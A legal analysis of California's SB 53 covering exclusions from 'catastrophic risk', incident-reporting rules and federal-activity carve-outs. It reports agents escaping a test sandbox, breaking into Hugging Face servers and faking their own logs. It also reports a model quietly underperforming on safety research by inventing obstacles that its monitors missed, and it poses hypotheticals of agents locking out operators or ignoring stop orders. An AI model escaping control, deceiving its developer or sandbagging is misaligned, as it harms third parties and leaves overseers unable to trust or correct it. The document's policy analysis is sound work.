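An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Security researchers often publish exploits so people can test their own systems. If a model outputs an exploit substantially similar to a published one, the public-information exclusion covers the risk from that information.

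The exclusion for public information doesn't cover an agent's actions, so it hardly affects an agent that goes on to use a published exploit. In Unit 42's case, the only public information was the exploits the agent downloaded. The agent also had to find systems to use them on. From a list of about 25,000 exposed systems in China, it sampled around 100, checked roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions.

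An agent can do serious damage with familiar methods, so the cyberattack provision would cover very little if the exclusion for publicly available information applied to an agent's commands. Clark found nothing new or sophisticated in any single technique of the ransomware attack. The harm came from running the commands on the victim's server, which a manual can't do. A developer might still object that an agent acts only by producing text, so each command is something "that a frontier model outputs". Because a public manual may contain every one of those commands, the exclusion, read literally, could then cover a whole attack.

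The exclusion therefore makes little difference for cyberattacks, and a developer gains little from showing that its model can produce only published exploits. If the model gives a published exploit to a person who uses it, the attack is probably outside the definition anyway, because a person is directing it. If the model uses the exploit without supervision, the exclusion doesn't apply.

Models can also help people find unpublished flaws. Anthropic's September 2026 report described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude in an automated search of network equipment and found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group kept its working exploits private, so the exclusion couldn't apply to them. But if the group uses one of those exploits in an attack its members direct themselves, the attack is probably still outside the definition, even though a model helped create the exploit.

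## Loss of control: which events count and which must be reported

The last item on SB 53's list of dangerous conduct is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This item lacks the conditions that narrow the others. The model doesn't have to help with a weapon or do anything that would be a crime if a person did it. It also doesn't have to act without human oversight, so the item covers a model that evades control while an engineer watches and tries to stop it.

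The text doesn't mention the model's intent either. The most workable reading is that the model must do something that takes it past a limit, for whatever reason. An agent that receives an order to stop and carries on from another machine has evaded control, and a court wouldn't need to decide whether it "wanted" to, but crashing and failing to respond wouldn't count. A developer could object that "evading" implies a purpose, so a model that drifts past a limit by mistake has evaded nothing. The word does suggest purpose, but the previous item on the list refers to crimes such as murder and theft, which depend partly on the offender's intent, and the Legislature added nothing similar here.

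Evading control isn't a catastrophic risk by itself, because the harm threshold still applies. A model that left its test environment, copied itself to a rented server and sat idle there for a month would have evaded control without hurting anyone. The developer has a catastrophic risk to assess if it can foresee the same model getting into a chemical plant's control system, where one accident could seriously injure more than 50 people, but not if the worst foreseeable result is a $40,000 hosting bill.

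### When the developer and the user want different things

The word "or" suggests that a model only has to evade the control of its developer or its user, not both. For example, a mining company might rent a frontier model to run its driverless trucks, while the developer keeps a connection through which it can suspend the model. The company gets annoyed by the suspensions and tells the model to cut the connection, which it does. The model is obeying its user, but it has evaded its developer's control. If the trucks could then run into a crowded work camp, the risk can count as catastrophic.

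But "control" can't include every rule a developer sets. Developers forbid criminal hacking in their terms of use, so on that reading any criminal who talked a model into helping would have caused it to evade control. The espionage group of 2025 did something like this when it posed as security firms to get Claude to cooperate. If that counted as evading control, this item would bring attacks that people direct back into the definition, and the human-oversight condition for cyberattacks would exclude almost nothing. A court would more likely read "control" as the practical ability to watch, restrict or stop a model. It could also point out that the statute requires the model to do the evading, whereas people did most of it in the espionage campaign.

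On that reading, once a developer publishes a model's weights, a downloaded copy has little developer control left to evade, though it can still evade the control of whoever runs it.

A model can also escape its user's control while doing what its developer trained it to do. For example, a hospital uses an agent to adjust drug pumps, and a pharmacist orders it to stop. The agent continues because the developer trained it to finish whatever it starts, and 60 patients are seriously injured. The text covers this case too. But if a user tells a chatbot to drop a safety rule and it openly refuses, the user hasn't lost any control, because the developer never gave users that power.

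When a company tests its own model, it is usually both developer and user, so the distinction disappears.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer assesses catastrophic risks in advance, but it has to report an event to OES only if the event is a "critical safety incident". AGORA's copy of the act lists four kinds:

| Event | Harm required | Does it depend on "catastrophic risk"? |
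|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Most likely harm above the threshold | Yes |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | None | Yes, because the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

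The exclusions apply to the rules on catastrophic harm and deception, which use the term "catastrophic risk", but not to the rules on model weights and loss of control, which don't use it. If 60 people die from a poison that someone made with a model's help, and the model only repeated a public manual, the deaths don't count under the rule on catastrophic harm because of the exclusion for public information. But if a thief steals a model, gets the same instructions from it and poisons one person, the developer probably has to report the theft.

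The rules on weights and loss of control also require little physical harm. One injured person is enough, and the injury doesn't have to be "serious". But no other kind of harm counts. If a foreign intelligence service copies all of a company's weights, the company has nothing to report under the rule on weights until somebody gets hurt. That may happen years later, in a place where nobody connects the injury with the theft.

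The rule on catastrophic harm leaves room for argument about how much harm it requires. Suppose a model acting alone attacks a dam and could have flooded a town, but an operator closes the gates in time and only three people are injured. The state could say that a catastrophic risk materialized and caused some harm. The more natural reading is that a risk of mass harm materializes only when mass harm happens. On that reading the rule adds little, because the public would usually learn of 50 deaths anyway, although a report could still reveal that an AI model was involved.

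That leaves the rule on deception as the only one that can apply when nobody has been hurt and little has been destroyed.

### An escape that damages only data or property

Many events therefore fall outside the reporting duty. If a model escapes and destroys $900 million worth of records without injuring anyone, the loss is too small for the rule on catastrophic harm, and the rule on loss of control doesn't count property damage. The developer has to report the event only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the rule on deception describes. If the escape had caused even a minor injury, such as a sprained wrist, the developer would have had to report it within 15 days, whether or not the model destroyed any property.

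Legislators seem to have left at least part of this gap knowingly. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes that addressed opponents' concerns, including "reducing the scope of certain categories" of incident to those that actually result in harm. The committee didn't name the categories, but the rules on weights and on loss of control are the most likely candidates because only they require death or bodily injury.

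OES has other ways to learn about an escape, but they are weak. Large developers send it summaries of their internal-use assessments, but these summaries describe risks and don't have to list events. Members of the public can also report incidents, though outsiders seldom know what happens inside a laboratory. Incident reports and the summaries are both exempt from California's public records law, so neither reaches the public directly. From January 1, 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about critical safety incidents, but the report won't cover events that don't qualify as such incidents.

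### What happened at Hugging Face

The best-known test of these rules came in July 2026, six months after the law took effect. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company was measuring its models' hacking ability. It had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran the models as agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells.

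On July 8, agents got past the isolation and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test, and by July 13 they had compromised parts of its production systems. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to clusters of machines, copied private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused accounts and systems belonging to customers of other companies. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

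There is no sign that anyone was hurt. The cost is harder to estimate, because it consists mostly of replacing stolen credentials, investigating, and rebuilding systems, including some of OpenAI's own. Even a high estimate would be far below $1 billion.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 staff traced a security alert to the hacking test but advised that the test didn't have to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked an internal service offline. OpenAI blocked some of the routes they had used and resumed testing on July 7, the day before the escape.

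Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an attacker had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, after a new alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably responsible. OpenAI published the news on July 21. It had also reported the flaws that its agents exploited to the maker of the affected software. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, with no indication of which ones.

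The state, which sued OpenAI in November, gives a partly different account. The California Attorney General's Office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the preceding weeks. It also says OpenAI claims to have learned of the loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, whereas OpenAI's report says OpenAI made the connection and informed Hugging Face.

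A report is due within 15 days of discovery. If the attack was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the report was due on August 4. The unauthorized internet access in May would be a separate incident with a deadline in June, if it was reportable at all.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

The attack involved two of the listed kinds of conduct, because the agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered or was supervising. Both models were very probably above the compute threshold. Even so, three of the four reporting rules are easy to rule out. The rules on weights and on loss of control don't apply because nobody was injured. The rule on catastrophic harm doesn't apply because the damage was too small, unless a court accepts that a catastrophic risk can materialize on a small scale.

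The rule on deception comes much closer to applying. It requires the model to use "deceptive techniques" against its developer, so tricks that fooled only Hugging Face wouldn't count. Mission Local reported that METR's investigation found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Those logs recorded what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems, so the deception was plausibly aimed at OpenAI.

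The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a byproduct of trying to solve the test, which suggests the defense that the agents were only trying to get the answers and OpenAI's controls were in the way. This defense is weak, because a burglar who disables an alarm to reach the jewelry still intends to disable the alarm.

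The statute's exception for evaluations applies only to the rule on deception, and it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. Press reports have described the exception more broadly. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local described reportable incidents generally as ones that happen outside an evaluation. OpenAI, however, was testing whether its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It could argue that testing whether a model can break through defenses invites the model to break through all of them, but OpenAI says it didn't intend the agents to attack its infrastructure or anyone else's. The exception applies even less clearly to the events of May, since some of them took place during training, on ordinary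 tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet.

The last and hardest requirement is that the model deceive "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute doesn't give a baseline for "increased". If the baseline is the risk OpenAI had previously recognized, the attack looks like strong evidence of an increase. In under 13 hours, agents that nobody had told to leave their test environment went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. A similar group of agents might attack a hospital network next time. OpenAI itself concluded that attackers may adopt such groups of agents.

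There are two good replies. OpenAI stressed that the main model was a prototype never meant for release, and that it lacked the safeguards on the models OpenAI sells. That addresses worries about its products, but the definition of catastrophic risk also covers development and internal use. The better reply is that the statute's wording requires the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk. Breaking into a company's servers shows a dangerous ability, but faking a log may show much less about the chance of 50 deaths. Still, a developer that can't trust its logs may not notice the next escape in time, which is presumably why the Legislature wrote a rule about deception.

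The attack was arguably reportable, and a developer acting in good faith could have concluded either way. Most public statements are based on the assumption that it wasn't. At the August 10 legislative hearing *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), OES official Jonathan Snow said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local's account of the hearing gives no reasoning from Snow about the rule on deception. METR's findings came out only in late August, so unless OES had seen the evidence privately, Snow spoke without the facts that matter most to that rule. OES later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem, which is true but doesn't settle whether this attack was reportable.

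In Executive Order N-9-26, Newsom asked officials to recommend by November 16, 2026 how to update the definition of critical safety incidents "to include a range of loss-of-control incidents", among them recently reported ones. That wording suggests his office thought the existing definition left them out, which is consistent with Snow's view. The most accurate official description is more cautious and comes from the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), her office's page about a bill that would expand the reporting duty, calls it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year met the threshold.

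OpenAI isn't known to have taken a public position on whether SB 53 required a report. In August it asked California to amend the law to "expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed the law, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI could have asked for a stronger law whether or not it thought the existing one required a report.

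The state's lawsuit doesn't show whether the reporting duty applied either. Its caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. A prosecutor could choose those laws because the reporting duty didn't apply, or because their remedies, such as an order to end a public danger, suit the case better.

### Two OpenAI disclosures of November 2026

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI described a research model that had gained limited internet access. The company considered this serious enough to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. If the access went beyond what OpenAI had allowed, the model probably evaded the company's control, but the rule on loss of control doesn't apply without an injury. The rule on deception would require that the model hid what it was doing, because a model that openly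 uses an available route hasn't deceived anyone. Despite the pause, OpenAI had no clear duty on these facts to tell OES about the event.

The second disclosure involves deception without an escape. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, also from November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when OpenAI framed it as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior.

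Inventing an obstacle is a deceptive technique, and the model used it against its developer. But it is doubtful that the model did so "to subvert the controls or monitoring". A model that pretends a task is impossible is avoiding work, and OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The case for reporting is stronger where the assigned work was to build OpenAI's own safeguards, because poor work then leaves the company with weaker controls than it thinks it has.

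The exception for evaluations probably covers the matched tasks if OpenAI designed them to bring out the behavior, but it does not cover what staff saw during ordinary work. Even outside the exception, somebody would have to show that the hidden poor work materially increased a catastrophic risk. A gap of six percentage points on coding tasks is weak evidence of that. The monitors' failure to detect the gap is stronger evidence, because OpenAI also relies on monitoring to catch more dangerous conduct.

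### Arguments over high reporting thresholds

The high bar has some advantages. Death and bodily injury are easy to recognize, which matters when a large developer can owe up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. "Loss of control" on its own is vague and could mean an attack on another company or an agent opening one web page it shouldn't have. The Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If every frontier developer had to report every such event, OES would have to pick out the few that matter. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* already lists how incident information is sorted among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks.

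A low threshold for reporting could also discourage testing. Companies find escapes partly by looking for them, so the developer that runs the hardest tests would file the most reports and look the most reckless. The Legislature evidently had this in mind when it exempted evaluations designed to elicit deception. Reports of security failures can also help attackers by describing unfixed flaws. SB 53 reduces that danger by keeping reports out of public records and asking only for a short, plain statement.

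The main counterargument is that an event that did little damage may reveal as much as one that did a lot. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of "incident" that includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, and describes this as consistent with research on safety. It doesn't claim that the definition is ready for use in a law. Still, if agents break into a code-hosting company and hurt nobody, that may be more because of the target they chose than because of any safeguard.

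SB 53's findings support this argument. The Legislature called timely reporting essential so that authorities hear about "ongoing and emerging risks" and can respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. A reporting duty that usually begins with an injury starts late for that purpose. *Trust but Verify* adds that policymakers who act too early risk entrenching ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. It calls on California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

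Companies have filled part of the gap through voluntary disclosure, on terms they set themselves. OpenAI gave the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research access to study the attack, but according to Mission Local it limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular behavior in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. The Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI later refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. An incident report under SB 53 wouldn't have supplied all of that, but it would have given the state an account of the attack without a subpoena.

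The arguments for a high reporting bar are strongest when a model's escape stays inside the developer's own test systems. Requiring a report there might penalize developers for testing carefully, and the state might learn little from it. The arguments are much weaker once a model enters another company's computers. Such break-ins are easy to define and should be rare, and the affected company may not know which developer to ask about them. Hugging Face did not know which developer to ask for four days after its announcement.

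## Lawful activity of the federal government

The second of SB 53's three exclusions from "catastrophic risk" covers any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". It is the only one that depends on whose activity the danger comes from rather than on what a model added to the danger.

Nuclear weapons show why a legislature might want to exclude lawful federal activity. The US Department of Energy designs them lawfully. If its scientists used a frontier model, the model could easily give expert-level assistance in creating a nuclear weapon, which is listed conduct even when people supervise every step. Without the exclusion, a developer might have to treat the country's own arsenal as a catastrophic risk. But a secret federal program to make a biological weapon would be unlawful under both federal law and a treaty the United States has joined, so its risk would stay in the definition.

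### Whose activity counts, and who decides that it is lawful

SB 53 doesn't define "federal government". The term plainly covers federal agencies and the armed forces, but not states, cities or foreign governments. Some bodies are harder to classify. The California National Guard answers to the governor until the president calls it into federal service, so whether the exclusion covers its use of a model could depend on who commands it at the time. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory belongs to the Department of Energy, but a private company runs it.

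SB 53 doesn't specify which law makes an activity "lawful". A federal agency that hacks a foreign ministry almost certainly breaks that country's law, and if that were enough to make the activity unlawful, the exclusion would cover little espionage. The Legislature more likely meant American law. Even then, California can't make a federal operation unlawful just by forbidding it. In *In re Neagle* (1890), the US Supreme Court ordered the release of a federal marshal whom California was holding for killing a man while guarding a Supreme Court justice. The Court held that a state can't punish a federal officer for carrying out a duty under federal law.

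SB 53 also doesn't specify who decides whether a federal activity is lawful. In practice the developer decides first, because it writes the risk assessment. If the Attorney General sued over a missing assessment, a judge would have to decide, perhaps without seeing classified facts. Courts often expect the party that relies on an exception to prove that it applies, which would be hard for a developer that doesn't know what the federal agency did.

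The exclusion covers only lawful federal activity, so a developer can't dismiss the risk of unlawful use by a federal customer. If the developer can foresee an official using an AI agent against a domestic target without legal authority, and the harm could be large enough, it has a catastrophic risk to assess.

### The contract and preemption clauses

Two more provisions defer to the federal government. They are in section 5 of the act, which has the force of law but isn't part of any California code, so someone who reads only the Business and Professions Code will miss them. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) yields to a frontier developer's contract with a federal entity, but only "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with the contract's terms. It also doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts (overrides) it.

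| | Federal-activity exclusion | Contract clause | Preemption clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Section 22757.11(c)(2)(B), repeated in the Labor Code | Section 5(d) | Section 5(e) |
| What it limits | The meaning of "catastrophic risk" | Any duty in the act | Any duty in the act |
| What must exist | A risk from lawful federal activity | A contract term that strictly conflicts with the duty | A federal law that overrides the duty |
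| Whom it helps | Any developer whose model poses such a risk | Only the developer that signed the contract | Every developer the federal law covers |

Suppose a developer builds a new frontier model for a federal agency that designs warheads. Under the exclusion, the developer doesn't have to assess the risk from the agency's lawful design work. It must still publish a transparency report with the model's release date and supported languages, because that duty doesn't depend on catastrophic risk. But if the contract forbids the developer to reveal that the model exists, SB 53's clause on federal contracts probably removes that duty too.

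Strict conflicts should be uncommon, though. A developer may redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, and the contract and the act don't strictly conflict if a redaction satisfies both. Giving an agency a model mainly for evaluation isn't deployment, so it doesn't require a transparency report. Conflict is more likely over incident reports, because the redaction rule covers documents that a developer publishes, not reports it sends to OES, and a secrecy term might forbid telling state officials anything.

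The contract clause applies regardless of the contract's purpose. It doesn't require that a secrecy term protect classified information, or that the contract predate the act. An agency and a developer could therefore agree to a broad secrecy term that exempts the developer from part of the law. The words "strictly" and "to the extent" narrow this exemption, and the developer would need an agency willing to sign.

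The preemption clause changes little, since federal law would override the act even without it. The contract clause narrows the act more, because a term in a federal contract doesn't ordinarily displace state law unless a federal statute or regulation gives it that force.

### What California could have required anyway

The US Constitution, not marginal risk, explains part of the federal-activity exclusion. It makes federal law supreme over state law, and courts have derived both preemption and intergovernmental immunity from that rule. Under intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government directly or single it out for worse treatment. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), it held that the state couldn't require a postal worker to get a state license to drive a mail truck.

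Private suppliers have less protection. North Dakota required companies that shipped liquor to military bases in the state to label the bottles and file monthly reports. The Supreme Court upheld those rules without a majority opinion in *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), even though they made supplying the bases more burdensome. SB 53 likewise regulates private companies and mostly requires paperwork.

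Two later cases show that a state can't avoid the federal government's immunity just by aiming its law at a contractor. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a workers' compensation law that applied only to people working for the federal government, mainly contractors' employees, at one nuclear site. The same year, in *GEO Group v. Newsom*, a federal appeals court ruled against California's ban on private immigration detention centers because the ban would have let the state control how the federal government detained people.

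California could therefore probably have required developers to assess and summarize risks from federal use, as long as it applied the same rules to risks from other customers. It couldn't have made an agency seek the state's approval before using a model, and federal secrecy law would have blocked much disclosure about military systems. So the exclusion omits some risks that the Constitution would have let California address, mostly from civilian work that isn't secret.

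In his message vetoing SB 1047, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in September 2025, Newsom disagreed with people who said that California had no part in regulating AI's "potential national security implications". A defender of the exclusion could reply that it spares California a lawsuit over the most sensitive uses of AI, and that Congress and the federal courts already oversee federal agencies. This argument is reasonable for military operations but weaker for a federal dam or hospital.

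### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, centered on the word "lawful". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked Anthropic to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

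Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It was also concerned that AI makes new things possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The department said that the law should be the only limit, and that no supplier should hold a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. The department also said it could no longer trust Anthropic because the company might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. It later dropped the claim about real-time interference and argued instead that Anthropic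 might supply a sabotaged update.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage by adversaries.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the first statute, but noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one.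 *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the designation. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case history from Clearinghouse, quotes the majority as saying that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The court had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, which was the reason for the prediction.

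Both lawsuits concern how the government treated Anthropic, so they don't settle whether autonomous killing or mass surveillance would be lawful. If Anthropic had been sure that both were illegal, and had trusted the department to agree, it would have had little reason to object to a term allowing only lawful uses. It objected because it thought some lawful uses were dangerous or that the law was out of date. SB 53's exclusion covers those same uses. If a developer warns that its model is too unreliable to choose human targets, and the military lawfully uses it that way, the exclusion most likely keeps the risk of the resulting deaths out of the definition of catastrophic risk. Surveillance seldom kills people or destroys property, so it would rarely reach the harm threshold even without the exclusion.

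The district court also found that Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts and couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Its two restrictions were written terms that it had no technical means to enforce. A developer in that position can't directly check whether a use is lawful.

An "all lawful uses" term wouldn't trigger the contract clause. SB 53 doesn't restrict what customers do with a model, so a developer can grant every lawful use and still write its assessments. The clause also covers only contracts between a federal entity and the developer itself. Anthropic's direct agreement with the department in July 2025 would qualify, but its contracts with the companies whose platforms the department used to access Claude wouldn't.

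### A cyber operation by the military, a contractor or the police

Suppose the US military lawfully gives a frontier model one instruction, to shut down an enemy's air defenses. The model works unsupervised, spreads into a power grid and causes more than 50 deaths. This could happen under existing terms, since by January 2026 Anthropic's policy for defense customers allowed offensive cyber operations. The operation is a cyberattack under SB 53 whether or not it is a crime, so the risk would count as catastrophic if the law didn't exclude lawful activity of the federal government.

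If officers supervised each step, the risk would probably fall outside the listed conduct, so the developer wouldn't need the exclusion. The military says it works this way, with people making the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict, says humans make final calls*.

If the enemy captures the model's attack tools and uses them against American hospitals, the exclusion does not cover the new risk, because that risk comes from the enemy's activity. The 2017 WannaCry attack similarly spread using EternalBlue, a tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

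The exclusion is better read as also covering a contractor that runs the same operation, as long as the contractor follows lawful instructions. The state could argue that the exclusion doesn't mention contractors, and that the Legislature mentioned federal contracts in section 5 and could have done so here. But the federal government does much of its work through companies, and an operation that a military commander orders and controls is still the government's activity in the ordinary sense. Federal courts draw a similar line when people sue contractors. In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to give a marketing company the government's immunity for recruiting texts it had sent for the Navy, because the company had allegedly gone beyond the Navy's instructions.

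If the contractor uses the model the next day to test a bank's network, the exclusion doesn't apply. The contract clause doesn't apply either, unless the contractor is itself the frontier developer.

The exclusion doesn't cover state police. Suppose the California Highway Patrol has a warrant to seize an extortion gang's servers and leaves the job to an unsupervised AI agent. The agent takes down a hospital's network by mistake, and 55 patients are seriously injured. The risk can still count as catastrophic even though the police acted lawfully. The danger to patients would be the same if the FBI had done it, so only federal supremacy can justify treating the two differently, since California needs no one's permission to regulate the companies that supply its own police. A joint operation would be harder to classify. Federal funding alone shouldn't make police work a federal activity, but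 having an FBI agent in command might.

### A model that escapes control during lawful federal use

The federal Bureau of Reclamation runs Shasta Dam in northern California. Suppose it lets an agent that uses a frontier model schedule the release of water. An operator orders the agent to stop, but the agent locks the operator out and opens the gates, and the flood seriously injures 70 campers. Running a dam is lawful, and the agent has evaded its user's control. Whether the exclusion applies depends on the word "from", that is, on whether the risk came from the bureau's activity or from the model.

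A developer would say that the flood risk came from the federal government's activity, since the agent could flood the valley only because the bureau had put it in charge of the gates. In ordinary speech, the risks from driving include brake failure, even though no driver wants it. The exclusion also does not require the government to intend the harm or to be its only source.

The state has the better argument, though not an overwhelming one. The bureau's activity was scheduling water, and its last order was to stop. The campers were hurt because the model did not follow that order, and the same model would be as dangerous at Oroville Dam, which the state runs. The Legislature listed evading control as a separate danger, and it would be odd for the exclusion to remove that danger whenever the user was federal. Under this reading, the exclusion would still cover nuclear weapons design and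 cyber operations in which the model does what the government lawfully ordered. The reading also fits the instruction that courts construe the act liberally.

The federal-activity exclusion is hardest to apply when a federal bureau has lawfully removed a shutdown switch that the developer supplied. The risk then comes partly from the government's decision and partly from the model, and SB 53 has no rule for mixed sources. The other-software exclusion applies only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The federal-activity exclusion has no such test, so the developer has a stronger argument under it.

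The answer matters less for a model that the developer also sells to other customers, because the developer has to assess that model's tendency to evade control anyway. The answer matters most for models built only for the government, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov.

If a flood occurred, the exclusion wouldn't affect the developer's duty to report the loss of control, though a contract or federal law might. But the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that can't see into the agency's systems may know about the flood without learning that its model opened the gates.

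## What an exclusion changes for developers, employees and injured people

A developer that decides an exclusion covers a risk, such as the flood at Shasta Dam, can leave that risk out of most of its SB 53 paperwork. Its published framework doesn't have to explain how it assesses or reduces the risk, and its transparency report doesn't have to include an assessment of it. The developer can also omit the risk from the summaries it sends to OES about dangers from its own use of the model. If the harm happens, the developer must report it only under the incident rules on model weights or loss of control, which don't mention catastrophic risk.

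A developer doesn't have to disclose that it relied on an exclusion. SB 53 requires developers to explain redactions in the documents they publish, but a developer that never assessed a risk has no assessment of it to redact.

An exclusion may also let cities and counties regulate the excluded risk, which developers may not want. Section 5 in AGORA's copy of the act overrides city and county rules adopted from 2025 onward that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city could argue that SB 53 doesn't override a rule about an excluded risk, because that risk isn't a catastrophic risk under the act. No court is known to have considered this argument, and other state or federal law might still block the rule.

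### What the companies' frameworks cover

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have all published documents about severe risks, although SB 53 may not have applied to all five at first. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI as the only company publicly known to be a large frontier developer as of January 26, 2026.

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a compliance framework, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy that may go beyond the law. Its announcement doesn't mention the exclusions.

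OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its compliance document for SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, while its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

A large developer can owe a penalty for breaking its frontier AI framework, but not for breaking a voluntary policy. So if it promises safeguards against an excluded risk only in a voluntary policy, it can break that promise without violating this part of SB 53. The result is less clear if the promise is in the framework. The state could argue that the developer must follow the whole document it published. The developer could reply that SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so the extra promise isn't legally part of it.

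OpenAI's framework refers to the statutory definition and gives its thresholds as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses, but it doesn't mention serious injuries or repeat the exclusions. It goes further than SB 53 by covering manipulation, such as election interference, and help for people who carry out cyberattacks themselves.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April 17, also covers manipulation and help with cyberattacks. Google doesn't present it as an SB 53 document, and it doesn't include the law's definition of catastrophic risk or its exclusions. It distinguishes "severe" harm from harm that is significant but not severe, but gives no numbers for either.

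Meta published version 2 of its framework on April 8 (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, but not radiological or nuclear weapons, both of which SB 53 lists. Meta could argue that its models pose no material risk from these weapons, but the law requires a framework to describe how the company would judge that. Meta's framework goes further than the law on fraud by including large losses from automated scams without requiring them to come from a single incident. A telephone scam against 100,000 people therefore fits the framework more easily than it fits SB 53.

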